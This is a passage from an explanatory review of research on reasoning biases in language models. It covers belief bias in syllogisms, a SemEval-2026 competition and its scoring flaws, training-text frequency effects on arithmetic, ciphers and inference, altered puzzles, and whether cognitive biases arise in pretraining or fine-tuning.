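Qwen2.5-32B's content effect is ((100 − 60.92) + (98.04 − 67.50)) / 2 = 34.8 percentage points, or 0.348. It fell to 0.096 when the model reasoned step by step before answering. Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.213 to 0.014 (0.017 in the paper's appendix). Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect significantly across the ten models as a group and brought accuracy above 89% in all of them. The effect did not fall in Qwen3-32B, which started with the smallest one.

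Believability affects people's judgements more when the argument is invalid, but in nine of the ten models, the truth of the conclusion made more difference when the argument was valid. For Qwen3-14B, the difference was 36 points on valid arguments and 6 on invalid ones.

This comparison is not entirely fair, because the experiments used different syllogisms. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the invalid conclusions at random, so some of their invalid arguments may be unusually easy to reject. In one, the premises are that no dogs are cats and no canines are cats, and the conclusion is that some dogs are canines.

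### Truth and validity inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias in the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. For each layer, they averaged the activations just before the answer over all the arguments that the model called valid, then subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that points from "invalid" to "valid". They calculated a second vector, from "false" to "true", using activations recorded while the model judged single statements such as "All evergreens are pines".

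To test whether these vectors affect a model's answers, they tried steering, which means changing the model's activations while it runs. They added the validity vector when the model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when it was going to answer "valid". Doing this in the late layers reversed nearly all the answers. The truth vector worked equally well on judgements of truth.

The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), with 0 meaning right angles. In the layers where steering worked, the similarity was about 0.5 to 0.6 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. As controls, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the validity vector with vectors for two other judgements, whether a request is harmful and which of two terms is broader, and found similarities between −0.17 and 0.13.

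Steering also worked across the two tasks. Adding or subtracting the truth vector could reverse a model's judgment of validity, and the validity vector could reverse its judgment of truth. In nine of the ten models, steering in at least one layer changed more than three quarters of the answers. Validity and believability similarly influence each other in people's judgments. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* describes experiments in which people judged quickly whether a conclusion was believable. They were slower and made more mistakes when its believability conflicted with the argument's validity.

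These results show that the models use overlapping directions for truth and validity. However, the shared direction could partly represent correctness in general, because neither control involves judging whether something is correct. A control that does, such as judging whether a word is spelled correctly, would help to settle this.

The overlap can't fully explain the content effect either. Models with more similar vectors tended to have a larger content effect, by about 0.06 for each 0.1 increase in similarity. But written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without making the vectors significantly less similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't explain why, but one of their observations suggests a reason. When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned first, fewer of its activations lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", so a small shift caused by the conclusion's plausibility would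 change fewer verdicts.

### Correcting the bias by steering

If plausibility shifts the activations in the wrong direction, adding a vector that shifts them back might remove the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over the whole validity task and subtracted its average over the truth task. They multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations in one layer whenever the model judged an argument.

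This reduced the content effect of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.348 to 0.072, but raised its accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was true. For Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and the reported accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% figure is identical to the one the paper gives for written reasoning, so it may be a copying error. Bertolazzi and colleagues also chose the layer that gave the best results for each model, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

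The correction does not show where the bias came from. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that it comes from the training text, in which most valid arguments probably also have true premises. A model would then see too few valid arguments with false premises to learn that validity and truth are different.

### A competition in ignoring content

SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, included a 2026 task on judging whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of their plausibility. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, split roughly equally among the four combinations of validity and plausibility. One syllogism has the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. One subtask used plain English syllogisms,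 and the others added irrelevant premises, eleven more languages, or both.

Three teams reached 100% accuracy with no content effect on the plain English subtask. Two of them used a language model to translate each argument into a standard form, then applied fixed rules to determine whether it was valid. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash reduce each argument to statements such as "All B are A". A program then checked these against the known valid forms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a similar combination.

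Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tried this division of labour with a much smaller model, Qwen3 4B. The model translated each statement into a logical formula, and an automated theorem prover decided whether the conclusion followed. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, also tested a solver that relied on translations by language models, mainly Llama 4 Maverick.

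The table shows results for plain English. The Gemini results come from the competition's test set of 191 syllogisms and the others from the training data. The content effect is in percentage points.

| Translation | Verdict | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed rules | 100% | 0 |
| None | Qwen3 4B | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B | 79.2% | 20.2 |
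| Qwen3 4B | Theorem prover | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Mainly Llama 4 Maverick | Solver | 74.7% | 26.3 |

The theorem prover greatly helped the small model, but Gemini needed little help. Qwen3 4B did worse when it had to judge the translated formulas itself. One likely reason is that the formulas still contained words such as "computer", which revealed the argument's topic.

A solver also depends on an accurate translation of the argument. Akinfaderin and Diallo's solver accepted only about half of the valid arguments. It rejected one because the translating model missed the double negative in the premise "There are no humans that are not made of glass," which means that all humans are made of glass. A translation error usually makes a valid argument invalid but seldom does the reverse, so the solver wrongly rejected far more arguments than it wrongly accepted. Akinfaderin and Diallo raised accuracy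 from 93.4% to 94.3% by using the solver only when five language-model classifiers split three to two.

The third perfect result shows that a logical solver isn't necessary. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a relative of BERT already trained on NLI, on about 23,500 syllogisms. A program had generated most of them, and some used nonsense words or symbols. The four combinations of validity and plausibility were equally common, so the model could not use plausibility to predict validity. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples was enough for a perfect score on plain English syllogisms, without the special penalties for bias that the team had designed. The success is narrow, since syllogisms have only 256 forms.

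Other small models did less well after training on symbols. *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced real words with abstract placeholders and reached 96.3% accuracy. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on a mixture of ordinary and logical language, and the best scored only 27.8 on the competition's combined scale.

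### One mistake costs 42 points

That scale makes small differences between systems look enormous. The competition calculated the combined score as

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

with the content effect in percentage points. It defined the content effect differently from Bertolazzi and colleagues. It compared the accuracy on plausible and implausible arguments, and also on valid and invalid ones, and averaged the four absolute differences. A model that tends to answer "valid" therefore has a content effect even if plausibility doesn't influence it.

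A system that gets 190 of the 191 test syllogisms right has an accuracy of 99.5%. With about 48 syllogisms in each of the four groups, the one error lowers its group's accuracy by about 2.1 points. That group appears in two of the four differences, so the content effect is about 1.04. The score is then 99.5 / (1 + ln 2.04), or about 58, compared with 100 for a perfect system, even though a single mistake is almost no evidence of whether the system is biased.

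Kartáč and colleagues show that even a completely unbiased system would usually appear biased. If it has the same underlying accuracy *a* on all four groups, with *N* syllogisms in each, chance differences produce an average content effect of about

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

An unbiased system with 98% accuracy and 48 syllogisms per group would show a content effect of 2.3 points by chance, which is more than Gemini 3 Flash showed on its own. Compared with simulations of an unbiased system, only four submissions to the plain English subtask had a significantly different content effect.

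The formula also gives a reason to doubt one result that seems to contradict the benefits of written reasoning in the Qwen and Gemma models. Akinfaderin and Diallo found that Llama 4 Maverick's content effect was 3.8 points when its prompt contained solved examples, but 10.1 when the examples included step-by-step reasoning. With only 200 syllogisms in the test, an unbiased model with 85% accuracy would show an average effect of 5.7 points by chance.

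Some of the competition's training syllogisms were mislabelled. Kartáč and colleagues checked 21 that their system had apparently got wrong and found that the official label was wrong in ten cases. In one, the premises were that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion was that no birds are not flightless. This syllogism is valid but was labelled invalid. They found no such errors in the test set, though some of its sentences were ambiguous.

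### Imitation or a similar pressure?

A model could make the same errors as people because it learned them from human text, or because the same conditions cause errors in both. The best evidence for imitation is that the errors match in detail. PaLM 2 shared particular fallacies with people, even when belief played no part, and larger models matched people more closely. Imitation would explain this, since a model that learns its training text better should also reproduce more of the mistakes in it. But larger models might also resemble people more because they have learned the same useful but imperfect rules of thumb.

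The differences between models and people are harder to explain as simple imitation. Models did better than people on the Wason task, made different mistakes there, and avoided the answer "nothing follows" much more strongly. The newer models were also more likely to reject a valid argument because its conclusion was false than to accept an invalid one because its conclusion was true, whereas people do the opposite.

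A model could learn this bias from text that contains no mistaken judgements of validity. Suppose half the arguments in its training text are valid, and that 95% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones have true conclusions. An argument with a true conclusion is then valid with a probability of

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.30) ≈ 61%

For an argument with a false conclusion, the probability is only

0.025 / (0.025 + 0.20) ≈ 11%

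A model that was unsure about the logic would therefore be more accurate if it also considered whether the conclusion is true. A false conclusion would be much stronger evidence that an argument is invalid than a true one would be that it is valid. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance exists whenever most valid arguments start from true premises. It also matches the direction of the bias in nine of the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. Frequency could have a similar effect if models are more likely to accept conclusions that appear often in their training text.

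Syllogisms may not be the best place to look for imitation, because syllogisms about artists, bakers and chemists are rare in ordinary writing. Betz and colleagues were worried about online debates, where many of the fallacies are informal. An informal fallacy, such as attacking a speaker instead of answering the argument, is a mistake in an argument's content rather than its logical form. These fallacies are common on social media, so models have had much more opportunity to copy them. The remedies for content effects would not help, since nobody can recognise an irrelevant personal attack while ignoring its content.

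Researchers could separate the explanations by training several copies of a model from scratch on slightly different text. For one copy, they could replace fallacious arguments with sound ones on the same subjects. If this copy still preferred true conclusions, imitation could not be the main cause. For another copy, they could leave the fallacies in and add many valid arguments with false premises and false conclusions. If its content effect fell, this would support the explanation Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect. Shaikh and colleagues' fine-tuning result already shows that balanced examples can teach a model to ignore plausibility, but it doesn't show why other models don't, because such training could correct the bias whatever its origin.

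## Which errors come from how often things are written?

Some of a model's errors may occur simply because certain material is rare in its training text. The rarity of negated sentences explained only part of models' difficulty with "not". Arithmetic is a better test of the effect of rarity, because it is easy to count how often each number appears and a correct method works equally well for all numbers.

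### Multiplying by 24 and by 23

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often whole numbers occur in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. The Pile is public, and so is GPT-J-6B, a model that trained on it, so they could compare the counts with the model's accuracy. They had GPT-J-6B multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and calculated

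gap = accuracy for the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy for the least frequent 10%

The model was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. With two solved examples in the prompt, it got 35.9% of the products right, and the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was 77.6 points. Where it was right 88.2% of the time, the gap was 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so the model had seen them many times.

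This correlation does not prove that frequency causes the errors, and Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim. Small and round numbers are probably more common in writing, but they are also easier to multiply. Multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, regardless of how often either number appears in text. To test whether frequency is a cause, researchers could train copies of a model on text in which they vary how often particular numbers occur.

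The gap also disappeared in one task. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B always converted decades into years correctly, however common the number was. When it converted years into months, it was right 56.7% of the time, with a gap of 58.7 points. Converting decades into years only requires adding a zero, and a model that has learned a reliable rule can apply it to rare numbers as well as common ones.

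### Ciphers that differ only in popularity

To separate frequency from difficulty, researchers need tasks that are equally hard but not equally common. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?"

The most common cipher shifts in C4, a large collection of web text, are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% correctly with each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. The prompt always named the shift and included an example.

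GPT-4 failed with a shift of 2 but succeeded with shifts of 1 and 3, a difference that difficulty cannot explain. Frequency does not fully explain the results either, because 13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, may differ from C4.

They found a similar pattern in sorting. In C4, alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order are about equally common.

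| Order | Mentions in C4 | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical | 95,942 | 80% |
| Words, reverse alphabetical | 629 | 32% |
| Numbers, ascending | 21,562 | 82% |
| Numbers, descending | 31,378 | 80% |

If GPT-4 simply had trouble sorting backwards, it should also have done worse with descending numbers.

The frequency of the answer matters too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of improbable words in a scrambled order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer, given the coded text, is proportional to

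P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, only one answer fits the coded text, so that answer's frequency makes no difference. For a model with an imperfect grasp of the cipher, several answers remain possible. If the coded text is 20 times as probable under the right answer as under a wrong one, but the wrong answer is 100 times as common in ordinary writing, the model will favour the wrong answer by 5 to 1. GPT-4 made errors of this kind, such as decoding the unusual name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". The formula describes the problem the model has to solve, and the model need not calculate the two factors separately.

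On this account, frequency should matter most when the context gives a model little other evidence. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) found this pattern with "may" and "must". "May" usually expresses possibility ("it may rain") and less often permission ("you may leave"), while "must" usually expresses obligation. Models trained on general text to predict the next word leaned towards the more common meaning only when the context didn't make clear which one was intended.

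*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested a simpler skill, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and replaced common words with rare ones. When six models answered yes or no, their average accuracy on one type of passive sentence fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with very rare ones. But accuracy on some sentence types did not fall when the judgement was based on the probabilities that models gave to sentences. The paper therefore warns against concluding that models lose their knowledge of grammar when words are rare. They may fail partly because they don't know how a particular rare verb behaves.

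The reasoning model o1 did much better on rare tasks. In a follow-up study, McCoy and colleagues found that it was about equally accurate on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. But many of its scores were close to 100%, which could hide a difference, so they made two of the tasks harder. When all the words began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

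o1 also used far more reasoning tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, though its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9% and 100%). Rare tasks can evidently require more reasoning even when the model gets them right.

### "Entails" because somebody wrote it

Frequency can also affect inference. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) identified two biases in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. One of them is attestation bias, a tendency to answer "entails" when the hypothesis itself appears in the training text.

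To test for this bias, the researchers replaced each premise with an unrelated one about the same people or things. For example, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" follows from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" but not from "George Bush resided in Texas." The researchers could not search the models' training text, so they judged whether a hypothesis was attested there by asking each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. The models wrongly answered "entails" about twice as often when the hypothesis was attested (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM).

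Attestation differs from plausibility, which drives the content effect. A particular small bakery in Leeds plausibly sells rye bread, but perhaps nobody has written this down. The claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck is false but appears in many texts. McKenna and colleagues' method does not separate the two well, since a model may call a statement true because it is plausible.

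"India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any other place and food. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the names in such inferences with random ones of the same type. The share of valid inferences that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 66.5% with rare names and to 55.3% with common ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to recall memorised facts, and that they reason less well in new situations about things that appear often in their training text.

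But random names also make sentences less plausible. One of the new premises was that Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith apples. Training data about a well-known place like Helsinki gives a model good evidence against this, which could explain why common names did more harm than rare ones. A better test would use superstitions, which are implausible but often written down, and plausible facts that are too unremarkable for anyone to write down.

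The second bias depends on the frequency of phrases rather than whole statements. The models were more likely to answer "entails" when the phrase in the hypothesis was more common than the one in the premise. This rule of thumb is useful because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one. "Sprint" is rarer than "run", and anyone who sprints also runs. But the rule doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it also applies to unrelated phrases. The researchers paired hypotheses with unrelated premises and replaced names with labels such as "location X", so that the models could not rely on remembered facts. The models wrongly answered "entails" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the hypothesis had the more common phrase.

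These biases can make a model look much better at inference than it is. For example, it is valid to infer that Google owns YouTube from the fact that Google bought it, but a model can get this right just from having memorized that Google owns YouTube. The reverse inference, from owning YouTube to having bought it, is invalid because a company can own something without having bought it. A model that relies on memory will still label it valid, since Google did buy YouTube. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when attestation pointed to the right answer and 10.8 when it pointed to the wrong one. The corresponding scores for phrase frequency were 53.5 and 43.2, a much smaller difference. However, McKenna and colleagues estimated phrase frequency from Google's collection of books, and a count of the actual training text might have shown a stronger effect.

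### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Newer models make similar mistakes when a question closely resembles a famous puzzle. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious.

One of the originals has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were maroon, the purple and yellow counts would both be 0, and so would the difference between them. But that difference starts at 2, and steps of 3 can never bring it to 0. The other two differences start at 2 and 4, so the other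 colours are impossible too.

The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. The model o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it repeated the argument for the original puzzle and found only that the argument no longer ruled out maroon. Failing to rule out that outcome does not prove that the chameleons can all become maroon, and o1 never mentioned the simple pairing.

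To check whether the models could solve the easy puzzles at all, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them with the same logic in a different setting. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table shows the accuracy of six models.

| Model | Original puzzles (97) | Easy versions (97) | Easy versions (64) | Same logic, new setting (64) |
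|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

The new setting helped all nine models tested this way, so the resemblance to the famous puzzle was probably part of the problem. However, the gain for o3 was only about three puzzles. Also, language models wrote the first drafts of the new versions, which may have made the wording easier for models to follow.

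The written solutions give more direct evidence of recitation. In 38 of its 97 solutions to the easy puzzles, o1 included steps or assumptions from the original puzzle. In 22 of those 38, it repeated the original solution almost exactly and got the wrong answer.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found similar errors with 149 variations on 25 puzzles. The best models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 59.7% and 58.4% of the variations, although leading models were nearly perfect on the originals. Some of the variations are themselves riddles, so not every error comes from reciting the answer to the original puzzle. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet, and the intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald.

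Fascendini and colleagues ran the most recent of these tests. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to the altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as if it still had a trick. The nine models differed a lot, and newer ones were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest drops in accuracy between the real and the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and was right 91% of the time across both kinds. Every other model treated more than a third of the altered riddles as if they still had a trick.

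Fascendini and colleagues also tested directly whether the models had memorised the real riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and the models that reproduced more riddles also solved more.

### Are people any different?

People are also better at familiar tasks. Most find it easier to recite the alphabet forwards than backwards, so GPT-4's trouble with reverse alphabetical order seems quite human. Its cipher results do not seem human, because anyone who can move letters back by one place and by three can surely move them back by two, although McCoy and colleagues did not test people.

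*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 42 models on 433 everyday reasoning problems. Human accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher on problems where a model's margin in favour of the right answer was one standard deviation larger. This held after controlling for how common the word sequences were, which itself made a difference of only about half a point. Problems that are hard for people therefore tend to be hard for models too, and the frequency of short phrases explains little of this. The similarity could have many causes, so it doesn't establish that people and models reason in the same way.

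People did better on the altered riddles and models did better on the real ones, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the models had memorised many of the riddles, while most of the people did not know them. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who had heard a riddle before. Someone who knows the cowboy riddle well might also reply that the horse is called Friday before noticing that the cowboy left on Monday. A fairer comparison would be to teach people the original riddles and then give them the altered ones under time pressure.

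Nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick, so expecting one is a sensible starting point. One could also defend the models this way, but Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still fail to check whether a trick is needed. A good reasoner would stop expecting a trick once the literal reading made sense.

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to do this, and the results mostly suggest that it helps. In the tests by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 got wrong. The two models differ in other ways too, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

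Extended reasoning can also give a model more opportunity to abandon the right answer. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows according to the Fibonacci sequence. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never grows. A model without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and used the Fibonacci sequence.

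McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why frequency could still affect a model that reasons at length. The model produces its reasoning by predicting text, so each step may favour common text. If it considers several lines of reasoning, it may also be more likely to choose one that leads to a familiar answer. They propose using ordinary code for some steps, since code decodes a shift cipher as reliably with a shift of 2 as with a shift of 3.

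It is unclear how much of the problem remains in the reasoning models of late 2026. The reasoning models in these puzzle tests date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Fascendini and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning. Their prompt also asked for only a one-sentence explanation, which left the models little room to notice that the puzzle's trick had been removed.

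## Which stage of training puts the biases in, and is data the only cause?

Testing a finished model cannot show which stage of training caused a bias. Song and colleagues, in their survey of reasoning failures, attribute cognitive biases in language models to pretraining text that reflects human errors, an architecture that makes the order of information matter, and later training that rewards the answers biased human raters prefer. To test such claims, researchers change one part of the training and keep the rest the same.

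### Swapping the fine-tuning data

For the claim about pretraining text, the survey cites *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, in which Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 cognitive biases. Each test compares a neutral control prompt with a treatment prompt that should trigger the bias. In one test of anchoring, a manager has to decide how much of the testing equipment to use for a new procedure. The control prompt simply asks for the percentage. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. People tend to move their answers towards such a number, which psychologists call an anchor. For most of the biases, the score is

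bias score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) / (larger of the two answers)

where k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. If a model answers 60% without the anchor and 75% with it, the score is 15/75, or 0.2.

To test whether biases come mainly from pretraining or from fine-tuning data, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two open pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two datasets each, a method they call cross-tuning. The datasets were Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants that OLMo's developers had used to fine-tune it, and Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks that Google had used to fine-tune T5. If biases come mainly from the fine-tuning data, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases. If they come mainly from pretraining, OLMo's biases should stay much the same whichever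 dataset it is fine-tuned on.

Fine-tuning also involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples. Itzhak and colleagues therefore repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds (numbers that determine the chance elements), producing 12 models. The seed mattered a lot for some biases. OLMo's score for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three runs on Tulu-2.

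The table shows the average over the three seeds for four of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Belief bias on valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing, anchoring and belief bias depended mostly on the pretrained model, but loss aversion depended on the fine-tuning data.

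Itzhak and colleagues compared all 32 biases at once by treating each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space. They measured how well the models clustered with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other one. Grouping the models by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and grouping them at random gave 0.014. An algorithm that split the models into two groups, given no information about their training, also reached 0.104. When the researchers used separate scores for each scenario, the algorithm's groups matched the pretrained models with two exceptions.

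Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of fine-tuning data, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with the same pretraining still differed considerably. On average, the distance between two models was 11% smaller if they started from the same pretrained model than if they did not, and 4% smaller if they shared fine-tuning data.

Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis with six models that other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 or Mistral, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another collection of conversations. Grouping the models by pretrained model again worked better than grouping them by fine-tuning data. But the two groupings overlap, because two of the three Llama models used ShareGPT and two of the three Mistral models used Tulu-2.

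### What "pretraining" includes

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. Their experiment did not examine the pretraining text, so it does not establish whether models inherit these biases from human errors in that text, as Song and colleagues suggest. T5 and OLMo also differ in more than their data. T5 reads its whole input in both directions and learned by filling gaps, while OLMo reads only from left to right and learned by predicting the next word. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, so differences in data are a more likely explanation in their case, but their developers have not published the pretraining text.

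The method may also underestimate the effect of fine-tuning. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their T5 models averaged 0.10 for belief bias on valid arguments and 0.19 for in-group bias (favouring one's own group), while Google's version, fully fine-tuned on Flan, scored 0.50 and 0.90. Heavier fine-tuning might therefore have left less of the pattern from pretraining. Both models are small and old, so the balance between pretraining and fine-tuning could be different in current models, which get much more training after pretraining.

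*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies social biases in models with the same architecture but different pretraining data, a comparison needed to isolate the effect of the text. Its tests measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotype than to its opposite, for instance that Italy is full of "lazy" rather than "diligent" people. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this preference rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards, even during fine-tuning. From an early stage, the preference was stronger for stereotypes whose words occurred together more often in the pretraining text. This is a correlation, but it supports the view that models acquire stereotypes from how often words occur together.

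Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Changing the mixture of two large text collections had little effect on the overall preference for stereotypes, which ranged from 61.0% to 63.5% on one test. This is probably because all large collections of web text contain similar stereotypes.

These results may not apply to framing and anchoring, which concern how a model uses information in the prompt rather than which words it associates with a group. But researchers could run a cleaner version of the cross-tuning experiment by fine-tuning all 25 of these models on the same instructions and then measuring the 32 cognitive biases. Any consistent differences would have to come from the pretraining text.

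### Why fine-tuning can still strengthen a bias

An earlier study by some of the same researchers seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with versions fine-tuned on instructions and found that the fine-tuned versions were usually more biased.

One of the study's tests was for the certainty effect, people's tendency to prefer a sure gain to a gamble that is worth more on average. The treatment prompt offers an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. The control prompt offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The $4,000 gamble is worth more on average in both prompts, but people often switch to the $3,000 when it is certain. The score is the share of answers choosing the $3,000 in the treatment prompts minus the share in the control prompts. The study measured belief bias similarly,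 by comparing arguments about real things with arguments about invented ones.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Certainty effect | Belief bias on invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-002) | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | Instructions and human ratings | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | 0.31 |
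| T5 | None | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.39 |

A bias score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a pretrained model judges well. When GPT-3 had to choose between products, it picked the last option almost every time, whatever the options were, so their content could hardly bias its choice. On the belief bias task, the GPT models became more biased as they became more accurate.

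Mistral's results hint that a bias can exist before fine-tuning without showing. When the prompt included a few unrelated examples of how to answer, the pretrained model's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the fine-tuned version's score without examples. The other pretrained models stayed close to zero even with examples, so this may not hold for all of them.

The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. *Instructed to Bias* compared models before and after fine-tuning, while the cross-tuning experiment compared models that had all been fine-tuned. If Flan and Tulu-2 both made every model more biased, swapping the datasets between models would not remove that increase, and the remaining differences between models could still come mostly from pretraining. The cross-tuning experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much bias fine-tuning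 adds in general.

Fine-tuning doesn't always push a model towards human behaviour, though. When OLMo's developers fine-tuned it, its certainty effect went from 0.00 to −0.13, the opposite of the human bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) reports more such reversals in seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study used questions from the benchmark that had supplied most of the tests for cross-tuning. Anchoring still went in the human direction in all seven models, averaging 0.16. The framing effect averaged −0.34, opposite to the human direction, although OLMo had shown a strong human-like one.

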